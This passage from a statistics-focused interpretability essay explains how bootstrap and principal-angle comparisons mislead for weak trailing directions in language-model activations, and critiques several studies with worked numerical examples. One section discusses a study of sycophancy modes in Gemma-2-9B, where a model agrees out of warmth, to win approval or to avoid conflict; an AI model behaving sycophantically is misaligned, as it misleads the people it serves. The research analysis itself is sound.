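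In *Rates of Bootstrap Approximation for Eigenvalues in High-Dimensional PCA*, Yao and Lopes (2021) prove that the bootstrap's error for the leading eigenvalues is at most of the order of the effective rank divided by √n, up to logarithmic factors, if each leading eigenvalue exceeds the next by at least a fixed fraction of the largest. The failures that El Karoui and Purdom found occurred in a model with a very large effective rank. For example, with a top eigenvalue of 3.1 in 500 dimensions, the effective rank is about 162, or five times the square root of the sample size.

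The three-direction example has an effective rank of only 21, but removing the first two directions raises it to about 250, because one variance of 4 and 997 variances of 1 remain. The third direction is therefore in almost the same situation as the top eigenvalue in El Karoui and Purdom's simulations.

### How the failure affects trailing directions

These results concern eigenvalues, but they arise because the bootstrap uses the sample spectrum in place of the true one, which also affects subspaces. In the three-direction example, sampling has already spread out the variances of the dropped directions, so the bootstrap starts from a gap of about 1.75 instead of the true gap of 3.

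Resampling spreads the eigenvalues again. In a typical resample of 2,000 texts, the most frequently drawn text appears six times. Each activation vector has a squared length of about 1,071, so that text contributes 6 × 1,071/2,000 ≈ 3.2 to the variance along its own direction. Extending the high-dimensional limit to weighted data gives the resample a largest noise eigenvalue of about 4.6 and a third concept eigenvalue of about 5.5, so the gap between them is less than 1. The same calculation also gives the angle between the resampled and full-sample estimates.

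| Direction | Actual error of the full estimate | Angle between resample and full estimate |
|---|---|---|
| First | 5.8° | 5.9° |
| Second | 9.5° | 9.6° |
| Third | 26° | 31° |

The bootstrap is accurate for the first two directions and somewhat pessimistic for the third, but it fails for weaker directions. If the third variance were 2.5 instead of 4, the full-sample estimate would be about 40 degrees from the truth and still useful. But in most resamples, a frequently repeated text would have a larger variance than the concept direction and would replace it among the three kept components, making the concept direction look like pure noise.

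A cut through a tie has the opposite effect. Suppose two directions both have a population variance of 4, and the analyst keeps only one. The estimated direction is then arbitrary within their plane, and the average squared cosine between estimates from two independent samples is 0.5. But the two sample eigenvalues are almost never equal. They typically differ by about 0.2 with 2,000 vectors, and resampling carries this accidental gap over as if it were a population gap. An arbitrary direction therefore looks fairly stable in the bootstrap, where, considering only noise within the plane, the average squared cosine between the resampled and full-sample directions is about 0.8, and the average cosine, with signs matched, is about 0.87.

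Yao and Lopes explain mathematically why tied eigenvalues cause problems for the bootstrap. An eigenvalue is not a differentiable function of the matrix at a tie. For example, if a matrix has eigenvalues 1 + t and 1 − t, the larger one is 1 + |t|, which has a kink at zero. The bootstrap relies on the sample responding to small changes as the population does, but at a tie the sample responds differently because it is always slightly to one side of the kink.

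### What a bootstrap cosine of 0.8 means

Researchers often summarize the bootstrap as an average cosine and call a direction stable if it exceeds some threshold. For a difference of means, the noise model behind the split-half step-up shows what such a threshold implies. Let the true difference have length s, and let the sampling noise in the full estimate have squared length ν. Resampling adds a second noise vector of about the same length, nearly perpendicular to the first. But the first remains in both estimates, because every resample comes from the same texts. The squared cosine between the resampled and full estimates is therefore

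c² = (s² + ν) / (s² + 2ν).

The squared cosine between the full estimate and the truth is s²/(s² + ν), which equals

2 − 1/c².

| Bootstrap cosine c | Squared cosine of the full estimate with the truth | Angle to the truth |
|---|---|---|
| 0.71 | 0 | 90° |
| 0.74 | 0.17 | 65° |
| 0.80 | 0.44 | 49° |
| 0.90 | 0.77 | 29° |
| 0.95 | 0.89 | 19° |

Pure noise gives a bootstrap cosine of about 0.71, whereas estimates from two disjoint halves of pure noise would have a cosine near zero. A bootstrap cosine of 0.8 is therefore much weaker evidence than a split-half cosine of 0.8. With a bootstrap cosine of 0.8, the estimate is about 49 degrees from the population direction, and a new sample of the same size would give a vector with a cosine of only about 0.44 to the first.

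### Moral foundations in OLMo

*How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) used the threshold of 0.8 to check directions for six moral categories in OLMo-2 1B, an open-weight language model. The categories come from Moral Foundations Theory, a psychological theory that divides moral judgment into concerns such as care, fairness and loyalty. Each direction was the weight vector of a linear classifier trained to separate 32 moral sentences from 32 matched neutral ones. The activations had 2,048 coordinates.

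Reblitz-Richardson resampled the 32 pairs 200 times, keeping each pair together, and compared each new weight vector with the original. The mean cosine was 0.74 to 0.80 in layers 0 to 5 and above 0.80 in layers 6 to 15, except for one category at 0.792 in layer 8. The main conclusions rest on the later layers. In the 7B version of the model, the mean cosine was above 0.80 for 110 of the 192 combinations of category and layer and between 0.72 and 0.80 for the rest.

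If these directions were differences of means, the early-layer values would imply errors of about 49 to 65 degrees. For classifier weights, the baseline for pure noise could be higher than 0.71. A classifier with far more coordinates than examples can fit every example, so its weights may depend mainly on which pairs appear in the resample and very little on how often they appear. About 63% of the pairs appear at least once, and if each of them contributed equally, pure noise would give a cosine of √0.63 ≈ 0.80, which is the same as the threshold.

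The directions in the study were not pure noise, because the classifiers separated new moral and neutral sentences almost perfectly. But accurate classification is weak evidence that a direction is precisely estimated, as the split-half studies showed. Repeating the bootstrap after randomly swapping the moral and neutral labels within pairs would give a more informative threshold.

Reblitz-Richardson had only 16 training pairs for each direction representing a moral dilemma and relaxed the threshold to 0.7. Of 240 combinations of dilemma type and layer, 239 passed. Pure noise would average about 0.7 or more under either calculation, so this result provides almost no evidence that the directions are precise. Smaller samples make estimates noisier but do not lower the baseline, so they don't justify relaxing the threshold.

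### The stability score in Neural FOXP2

Neural FOXP2 (Saha, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) applies the bootstrap to subspaces. The method changes the default language of Llama-3 8B from English to Hindi or Spanish by shifting the model's internal features. To find the directions of the shift, Saha and colleagues write prompts with the same meaning in each language, subtract the English features from the target-language ones, and take the leading singular vectors of the differences.

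They then resample the meanings and recompute the r-dimensional subspace in each layer. For each pair of resamples, with projectors P and Q, they compute trace(PQ)/r, which is the average squared cosine of the principal angles. A layer's score is the median over all pairs. Computing it doesn't require matching the signs or order of basis vectors between resamples. To choose which layers to edit, they multiply each layer's score by the share of variance that its subspace explains, and look for a run of neighboring layers with a high total.

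The score is an average over directions, so it can hide an unstable trailing direction. If one of ten directions turned by 90 degrees and the other nine stayed fixed, the score would still be 0.9. Choosing layers partly for their high scores also biases those scores somewhat upward, unless the analyst measures them again on new data.

Saha and colleagues report a bootstrap stability of 0.91 for the full method, 0.52 for a version without the restriction to selected features, and 0.41 for edits outside the chosen layers. These numbers are hard to convert into angles because they may not be the subspace score. The same column gives 0.18 for asking the model to answer in Hindi or Spanish, which involves no subspace.

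### Agreement on different texts

Resamples of one dataset, like split halves, share any bias in how its author wrote the texts. Reblitz-Richardson therefore also estimated directions in the 7B model from the Moral Foundations Vignettes, a set of short scenarios that psychologists had validated separately. With five vignettes per category, the mean-difference directions from the two datasets had absolute cosines of only 0.07 to 0.21.

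Noise alone could explain cosines this low, though different texts may also produce truly different directions. Reblitz-Richardson attributes the low cosines partly to the small number of vignettes. In the noise model above, a direction estimated from 32 pairs with a bootstrap cosine of 0.8 has a squared cosine of 0.44 with the true direction. For a direction estimated from five equally noisy pairs, the squared cosine would be about 0.11. Even if both datasets had the same population direction, the expected cosine between the two estimates would be √(0.44 × 0.11) ≈ 0.22.

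## Why weak trailing directions create false divergence between layers and contexts

Researchers often compare a concept's subspace between two layers of a model, or between two contexts such as languages or prompt formats. They can compare layers directly because all layers of a transformer share one coordinate system: each reads from and adds to the same running vector for each token, the residual stream. But both subspaces are estimates, and their sampling errors can make them look different even when the population subspaces are identical.

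### How two estimation errors combine

Let P and Q be the population projectors of the two layers, and P̂ and Q̂ their estimates. By the triangle inequality,

‖P̂ − Q̂‖ ≤ ‖P̂ − P‖ + ‖P − Q‖ + ‖Q − Q̂‖.

The left-hand side is the sine of the largest measured angle, and the middle term on the right is the sine of the largest true angle. The measured difference can therefore be above or below the true one by as much as the sum of both estimation errors. The same inequality holds for the largest principal angle itself. In the three-direction example, each estimate of the third direction is typically off by 26 degrees, so two layers with the same population subspace could appear as much as 52 degrees apart.

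With independent samples, the angle is typically smaller than that, because the two errors are nearly perpendicular, as they are for split halves. The cosine between the two estimates is therefore about the product of their cosines with the true direction. For the three directions, these products are about 0.99, 0.97 and 0.81, which give measured angles of about 8, 13 and 36 degrees. An analyst who expects identical subspaces to have angles near zero would wrongly conclude that the third direction had changed.

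### How a weakening direction looks like a rotating one

Now suppose the variance along the third direction is lower in the second layer, but the direction is unchanged. The analyst still has 2,000 independent vectors per layer, and the first layer keeps its eigenvalues of 50, 20 and 4.

| Third eigenvalue in the second layer | Error of that layer's third direction | Measured angle between the layers' third directions | Average squared cosine of all three angles |
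|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 26° | 36° | 0.86 |
| 3 | 33° | 41° | 0.83 |
| 2.5 | 40° | 47° | 0.80 |
| 2 | 55° | 59° | 0.73 |
| 1.6 | 90° | 90° | 0.64 |

The first two angles stay at 8 and 13 degrees in every row. The third reaches 90 degrees because a variance of 1.6 is below the detection threshold of about 1.71, so the second layer's third component is noise. A real sample would often give a somewhat smaller angle, because the threshold is sharp only in the limit.

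If these rows were five successive layers, a plot of the largest angle against depth would rise steadily to a right angle, and the model would appear to move the concept gradually into new directions even though nothing had rotated. This can happen without any drop in the concept's variance, because the error depends only on the ratio of that variance to the background's. If the background variance rose by 60% and the concept's variances stayed the same, the third ratio would fall from 4 to 2.5, and the measured angle would again be 47 degrees.

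Contexts often differ in the amount of data too. Suppose a researcher has 2,000 vectors from English texts and only 500 from Yoruba texts, with the same eigenvalues and the same population subspace. The measured angles between the two estimated subspaces would be about 13, 21 and 52 degrees. A second English sample of the same size as the first would give 8, 13 and 36, so the Yoruba subspace would seem to differ more from the English one just because it was estimated from fewer vectors.

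The usual summary numbers differ in how sensitive they are to a single unstable direction, which determines the largest angle but may barely change an average. In the last row of the table, the average squared cosine is 0.64, which could be mistaken for a moderate change spread over the whole subspace. With 50 directions, losing one would lower the average by only 0.02. But large subspaces tend to include many trailing directions, and if 20 of the 50 were noise, the average would be about 0.6 even if the other 30 agreed perfectly.

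### How shared texts can hide a difference

Most studies run the same texts through every layer, so an unusual text disturbs all the estimates at once. Let θ₁ and θ₂ be the errors of two estimates of the same direction, and let r be the cosine between the directions in which they err. The cosine between the estimates is then

cos θ₁ cos θ₂ + r sin θ₁ sin θ₂.

Independent samples have r close to zero. If r is 0.8, the measured angle between the third directions in the original example falls from 36 to 16 degrees, even though each estimate is still 26 degrees from the true direction.

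The problem is more serious when a direction is below the detection threshold in both layers. Both sines are then 1, and the measured cosine is r. With r at 0.8, two directions made entirely of noise would be 37 degrees apart, and an analyst could mistake them for a stable feature of the model. Neighboring layers are especially prone to this error because each layer adds only an update to the vector it receives, so a text's activations in the two layers are similar. Estimates of strong directions contain little noise, so the effect on them is small. For the first direction in the example, the second term of the formula adds at most 0.01 to the cosine.

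A shared baseline has a similar effect when researchers compare contexts. Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026), in *Gotta Catch them all*, study three hypothesized modes of sycophancy in Gemma-2-9B: agreeing out of warmth, to win approval, and to avoid conflict. They gave the model 948 situations involving social pressure, running each with a system prompt for every mode and with a neutral prompt. For each situation, they subtracted the neutral activation from each mode's activation, then took the top 50 principal components of each mode's differences.

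The subtraction removes the situation's content, which otherwise dominates the activations, but it also puts the same neutral activation into all three differences. If the prompts' effects on a situation are independent and equally variable, any two modes' differences have a correlation of 0.5 for this reason alone. Adding more situations would not reduce this correlation, because the variation of the neutral activation is part of each mode's population covariance. Subtracting a differently worded neutral prompt for each mode would reduce it.

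### Measuring a noise floor and correcting for it

The noise floor is the divergence that sampling error alone would produce. An analyst can measure it with split halves and use the same halves to keep shared texts out of the comparison between layers:

1. Choose the number of directions in advance, and use it for both layers.
2. Divide the texts at random into two halves of equal size, keeping texts from the same template or topic together. Use the same division for both layers.
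3. Estimate four subspaces, one for each combination of layer and half.
4. Compute the principal angles between the two halves within each layer. These are the two noise floors, and their cosines are the reliabilities of the directions.
5. Compute the angles between the first layer's estimate from one half and the second layer's estimate from the other half. Do this for both pairings and average the cosines.
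6. Divide each cosine between layers by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities.
7. Repeat this for many random splits, and report every angle with an interval that reflects the number of independent texts or templates.

Step 6 works because noise multiplies the expected cosine between two estimates by cos θ₁ and cos θ₂, where θ₁ and θ₂ are the angles between each estimate and its true direction. If the true directions differ by an angle φ, the measured cosine is about cos θ₁ cos θ₂ cos φ. The reliabilities are cos² θ₁ and cos² θ₂, so the square root of their product is the factor to remove. In 1904, Charles Spearman introduced the same correction for correlations between noisy measurements.

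The next table shows the procedure's results when the third eigenvalue is 4 in the first layer and 2.5 in the second. Each half has only 1,000 vectors, so all the cosines are lower than for the full samples.

| Direction | Reliability in the first layer | Reliability in the second layer | Cosine between layers | Corrected cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Second | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
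| Third | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.47 | 1.00 |

The third directions in the two layers are 62 degrees apart. The noise floors are 48 degrees in the first layer and 71 degrees in the second. If the subspaces are the same, the angle between layers should fall between these two floors. An analyst who measured only the first layer's floor would see that the angle exceeds it and report a change that did not happen.

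The procedure can also detect a real change, but noise makes the change hard to see, so the measurement must be precise. If the second layer's third direction had rotated by 30 degrees into the background, the measured angle between layers would rise only from 62 to 66 degrees. The corrected cosine would fall from 1 to 0.87, the cosine of 30 degrees.

The correction should handle each angle separately. Applying the same division to the average squared cosine gives 0.98 for this example, because one average cannot account for reliabilities that differ between directions. The correction also assumes that each direction in one layer corresponds to a single direction in the other. If a real rotation mixes directions of different strength, the principal angles no longer match the reliabilities one to one. The analyst can then still compare the angles with the noise floors but cannot convert them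 into exact true angles.

Comparing concept vectors against a noise floor sometimes reveals a real difference despite high cosines. Scherbakov and colleagues inserted the same stories into five prompt formats and computed concept vectors from each. In Qwen3-8B, the mean cosine between formats was 0.92 to 0.97, and they describe the vectors as almost identical. But those cosines correspond to angles of about 14 to 23 degrees, while vectors from random halves of the stories were only 6 degrees apart. Sharing stories would make the formats look more alike, so the larger angles show that changing the format rotates the vectors.

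### When the reliability is too low to correct

The correction fails when a reliability is near zero, because it divides by a small number that is mostly noise. In 1,000 dimensions, the cosine between two unrelated directions typically deviates from zero by about 0.03. Suppose the subspaces are identical, but the third direction's reliability is 0.67 in the first layer and only 0.04 in the second. The cosine between layers is then about 0.16. Measuring the second reliability as 0.07 would give a corrected cosine of 0.76, while measuring it as 0.01 would give 2.0, which is impossible for a cosine.

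Pure noise in both layers can look like perfect agreement. The cosines of principal angles are never negative, so all the measured values would be small positive numbers of similar size, and their ratio could be close to 1. An analyst should therefore apply the correction only to directions whose reliability is clearly above chance in both layers. For the other directions, the data do not determine whether the layers agree.

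If the third eigenvalue is 1.6, for example, the second layer's halves have no overlap in the limit, and no correction can recover the true angle. With 10,000 vectors instead of 2,000, the reliability would rise to 0.33 and the correction would work again. Estimating this direction as accurately as the third direction in the first layer would take about 22,000 vectors.

### A test of whether two subspaces are equal

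Silin and Fan (2020), in *Hypothesis testing for eigenspaces of covariance matrix*, developed a formal test of the hypothesis that two population subspaces are the same. The simplest version uses the sine of the largest angle. For samples of n₁ and n₂ vectors, it works as follows:

1. Compute the estimated projectors P̂ and Q̂ and the statistic T = √(n₁n₂/(n₁ + n₂)) ‖P̂ − Q̂‖.
2. Resample each dataset separately, and compute the new projectors P° and Q°.
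3. Compute T° = √(n₁n₂/(n₁ + n₂)) ‖(P° − P̂) − (Q° − Q̂)‖.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times. Reject equality at the 5% level if T is larger than 95% of the values of T°.

Subtracting P̂ and Q̂ in step 3 removes any difference between the two estimates, so T° reflects only how much each one varies around its own center. The resampled values therefore indicate how large T would be if the population subspaces were equal, even when they differ. The p-value is the share of resampled values at least as large as T. The formula printed in Silin and Fan's algorithms instead counts the values at or below T, which would give a p-value near 1 for a large difference.

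An analyst can resample by giving the texts random Gaussian weights, as in the weighted bootstrap, or by drawing Gaussian data with the measured covariance. In the second method, a single draw from a Wishart distribution gives the whole resampled covariance matrix, so the analyst doesn't have to generate a new weight for every text.

Silin and Fan's main version replaces the operator norm with a norm designed for projectors. It sets aside half of each sample and uses those halves to find a compromise subspace close to both estimates. It then divides the difference P̂ − Q̂ into blocks, according to whether each direction lies inside or outside the compromise subspace. Small sampling noise mainly affects the block that connects inside to outside, so the other two blocks are nearly zero if the subspaces are equal. A large real rotation makes those two blocks noticeably nonzero, so including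 them helps the test detect it. The analyst can also restrict the test to small parts of the connecting block. Testing smaller parts gives better control of false alarms in theory but can miss a difference spread over many coordinates.

The theorems require several conditions that activation data can easily violate:

- The two samples must be separate, and the vectors in each must be independent with mean zero. Two layers that process the same texts do not satisfy this, but taking each layer from a different half of the texts does.
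- Products of two coordinates inside the subspace must be uncorrelated with products of two coordinates outside it. This holds for Gaussian data but not if some texts produce longer activation vectors than others.
- The tails must decay at least as fast as a stretched exponential. This allows heavier tails than a Gaussian, but extreme coordinates still make the error bounds worse.
- The sample must be large relative to the gaps between eigenvalues.

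The last condition is by far the hardest to meet for trailing directions. For each direction in the subspace, Silin and Fan divide every other eigenvalue by its distance from that direction's eigenvalue, sum the results and add a term for the nearest gap. The total is about 23 for the first direction in the example, 56 for the second and 336 for the third. With Gaussian data, and if the condition's unspecified constants were 1, the three-dimensional subspace would need more than a trillion vectors per layer, and the first two directions alone would need about 25 billion. Even with that many vectors, the bound on the test's false-alarm rate would be loose, because it includes a term that shrinks only as n^(−1/8). Halving that term takes at least 256 times as many vectors.

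These conditions are sufficient but not necessary, and Silin and Fan report good results in simulations. For trailing directions, though, the test has the same weaknesses as the bootstrap. Resamples exaggerate the noise for a direction near the threshold, so the test will rarely give a false positive there but will also miss real rotations. When the cut splits a group of tied directions, the resamples understate the noise, and the test can reject equality for two samples from the same source. The theorems exclude this case by assuming that the analyst keeps all the directions in a tied group or none.

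A rejection also does not show how large the difference is. With enough data, the test would reject equality for layers that differ by one degree. If the test does not reject, the third direction may just be too noisy to compare. The corrected angles and their intervals are more informative in both cases.

### What a comparison with random subspaces can show

Many published studies compare their angles with those between random subspaces. This baseline can show that two subspaces are more alike than unrelated ones would be, but it cannot show that they differ, because two noisy estimates of the same subspace can be nearly as far apart as random subspaces. In the example with a third eigenvalue of 1.6, the third angle is at chance level even though the true directions are identical.

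In *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds*, Kumar, Prasad and colleagues (2026) used random subspaces to support a claim of overlap, which is an appropriate use for them. They studied concepts involved in two-digit addition and multiplication, such as carries and answer digits, in three language models. They called two concepts' subspaces superposed if the smallest principal angle between them was more than 10 degrees below the 5th percentile for 1,000 random pairs of subspaces with the same dimensions. On average, 78% to 91% of concept pairs met this criterion, depending on the model and task.

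This result depends only on the best-aligned pair of directions, so trailing directions have little effect on it. Passing the test shows that two concepts share at least one direction, but their subspaces may still differ. The pairs that failed may have separate directions, or noise may hide their overlap. To decide whether a geometric shape belongs to a concept, Kumar and colleagues remove the subspaces of related concepts and refit the shape instead of relying on these angles.

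Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, used principal angles to argue for both similarity and change between layers of Gemma 2 2B. From each layer's sparse autoencoder, they took the dense latents, which are learned features active on more than 20% of tokens, and computed the median principal angle between the spans of these latents for every pair of layers. Layers 0 to 4 had similar subspaces, as did layers 10 to 22, while the last few layers differed strongly from earlier ones. For comparison, the spans of 100 randomly chosen non-dense latents had median angles near 90 degrees.

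This baseline supports the claim that the dense subspaces persist within each group of layers. It does not show how much of the difference between groups is real, because Sun and colleagues did not compare dense subspaces from two autoencoders trained separately on the same layer. When they lowered the threshold to 10% of tokens, the same groups appeared but the overall similarity dropped. They attribute the drop to the greater variability of moderately dense latents, which act much like trailing directions here.

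Other evidence from the same study suggests that the change in the last layers is mostly real. Dense latents that promote words with a particular first letter appear only in the final layer. Sun and colleagues also removed the dense subspace from the activations of layer 25 and trained a new autoencoder on what remained, which learned very few dense latents. It would have learned many if it could easily have found dense directions elsewhere, so the dense subspace of that layer is probably quite reproducible.

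Random subspaces are least suitable as a baseline when researchers want to show that two concepts are separate. In *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, Miao and Ungar (2026) compared the directions that predict whether a model will answer correctly with those that predict its stated confidence. They reduced the activations to 200 dimensions and extracted ten directions for each property, removing each direction before fitting the next. The mean angle between the two subspaces ranged from 76.0 to 79.6 degrees across layers. The mean angle for random subspaces was 79.1 degrees, and Miao and Ungar took the similarity between these angles as a sign that the two properties are separate.

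Two estimates for the same property might have given almost the same mean angle. If only the first of the ten directions were reproducible, with an angle of 37 degrees between halves, and the other nine were noise, the mean angle between the halves would be about 75 degrees. It is plausible that the later directions are mostly noise, because each new direction has to predict what the earlier ones could not, and little may remain after the first few. Without a noise floor for each property, we cannot tell whether a mean angle near the random level comes from separate subspaces or poorly estimated ones.

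Miao and Ungar's removal tests provide better evidence. When they removed all ten accuracy directions, a new classifier for confidence kept 96% to 99% of its explained variance. When they removed the confidence directions, the accuracy predictor kept 72% to 96%. Removing a property's own directions reduced its predictability to about zero. Directions that predict nothing have little effect on these tests, so noise in the trailing directions hardly changes the results. The results support the view that the accuracy and confidence directions are largely separate, although the loss of up to 28% suggests some overlap in certain layers.

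Their single-direction comparisons can also be checked against noise. The weight vectors of the two main predictors had a cosine below 0.04. Even if each had a reliability of only 0.3, the corrected cosine would be below about 0.13, so the vectors would still be nearly orthogonal. In a separate comparison of mean differences, the cosine between confidence and accuracy fell to −0.63 when the model had to rate its confidence and solve the problem in the same response. Independent noise could not produce this value, because it pulls cosines toward zero. Shared noise might contribute, however. If the confident answers were often wrong, the same activations would enter the two differences with opposite signs. Estimating each difference from a different half of the questions would rule out this effect.

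### Tail angles between modes of sycophancy

Jain and colleagues interpret the trailing directions themselves. They counted how many of the 50 principal angles between two modes in layer 18 had a cosine above 0.9.

| Pair of modes | Cosines above 0.9 | Mean cosine |
|---|---|---|
| Warmth and conflict avoidance | 17 of 50 | 0.773 |
| Warmth and approval seeking | 13 of 50 | 0.745 |
| Approval seeking and conflict avoidance | 8 of 50 | 0.678 |

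The most closely aligned directions had cosines near 1, and Jain and colleagues interpret them as a general shift toward sycophancy. The least aligned had cosines of 0.55 to 0.70 and explained the least variance. Jain and colleagues describe them as carrying the most information unique to each mode. But weak directions would have the lowest cosines even if the modes shared the same subspace, as in the three-direction example. The table doesn't include a comparison between two halves of the data for one mode, so it can't be used to distinguish between these explanations.

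A flat spectrum mixes the kept directions with the dropped ones, which lowers both the mean cosine and the count. Jain and colleagues recognize that a flat spectrum can lower the mean, but they attribute this to rotation of the components within the subspace and therefore prefer the count. Such rotation affects neither measure, because principal angles don't depend on it. In the three-direction example, the third directions from two samples have a cosine of 0.81, so the count would exclude a direction that is identical in both populations.

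Noise alone could explain the ranking of the three pairs. If the subspaces were identical, all directions within a mode were equally reliable and the errors were independent, reliabilities of 0.85 for warmth, 0.70 for conflict avoidance and 0.65 for approval seeking would produce mean cosines within 0.004 of those in the table. Shared situations and the shared baseline complicate the real calculation, but within-mode splits would show whether these reliabilities are realistic.

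The modes themselves probably differ. The average shifts for the three modes, which are much easier to estimate than 50 principal components, had cosines of 0.87, 0.75 and 0.63, in the same order as the table. A linear classifier also distinguished the modes with 96.7% accuracy when the situations induced them without any persona in the prompt. But it is doubtful that the low-variance tail contains what is unique to each mode.

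The trend across layers is similarly ambiguous. For warmth and conflict avoidance, the number of cosines above 0.9 rose from 17 in layer 18 to 37 in layer 34. The two modes may have converged, the components may have become easier to estimate, or the noise from the shared situations may have become more similar. Some convergence seems likely, because the centers of the two groups also moved much closer together relative to their spread.

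### Weak directions that affect behavior

A direction with little variance can still have a large effect on what a model does, so dropping every trailing direction could discard something important. But a large effect does not make the estimate of that direction more accurate. To claim that such a direction differs between two layers, a researcher needs either enough data to estimate it in both or a causal test.

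In a causal test, researchers change the activations along the estimated direction and observe the effect on the output. Kumar and colleagues removed each concept's subspace from the activations and found that accuracy fell by 12.6 percentage points on average. Removing only the directions occupied by the concept's geometric shape, at most five, lowered it by 7.7 points, so directions outside the main shape can matter. The right control is to remove random subspaces of the same dimension, which shows how much any intervention of that size would reduce accuracy.

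Causal tests on sycophancy give little evidence that the trailing components affect behavior. Jain and colleagues added the average shift for approval seeking to a neutral run. Keeping only the shift's leading eight components recovered 98% of the change in behavior, while keeping 32 recovered 77%. The results for the other two modes varied too much to interpret. In layer 18, removing 32 components from any of the modes had less than 0.3% of the effect of removing the whole layer's output, after subtracting the effect of random directions. Jain and colleagues did not test the remaining 18 components separately.

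*Arithmetic in the Wild* shows how a causal test can resolve questions that the angles between subspaces cannot. It used distributed alignment search, which trains a subspace to find one whose contents determine a model's answer. The researchers trained a separate subspace for each of several tasks in Llama-3.1-8B, including adding numbers and counting forward through the months. The overlap between tasks peaked in similar layers. On its own, such a peak could arise because the method finds a well-defined subspace only in layers where the model has the relevant information. In other layers, training barely constrains the directions, so they could differ between tasks for no meaningful reason. Retraining on the same task with another random seed would provide the noise floor.

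The researchers instead transferred activations between tasks. They copied the relevant part of the activation from a prompt such as "6+8=" into a question about months, and the model often answered "February", the month that 14 corresponds to. When they copied activations from month questions into addition prompts, the model output the predicted sum in more than 60% of cases, counting answers that were exactly 100 too large. This shows that the tasks share a representation of the sum, even if some estimated directions don't match.

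A noisy estimate makes a negative result in a causal test harder to interpret. When the third eigenvalue is 2.5, the estimated direction is 40 degrees from the true one, so removing the estimated direction leaves about 42% of the true component's squared length in the activation, which the model may still be able to use. If the intervention has little effect, the true direction may be unimportant, or the researcher may have removed the wrong one.

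Researchers can also check for false divergence with an intervention. They apply the first layer's estimated direction in the second layer, on texts used for neither estimate, and compare its effect with that of the second layer's estimate. If the concept rotated far enough between the layers, the second layer's estimate should work better. If the concept only became weaker, the first layer's estimate should work better, because it is 26 degrees from the true direction and the second layer's estimate is at least 40 degrees away.
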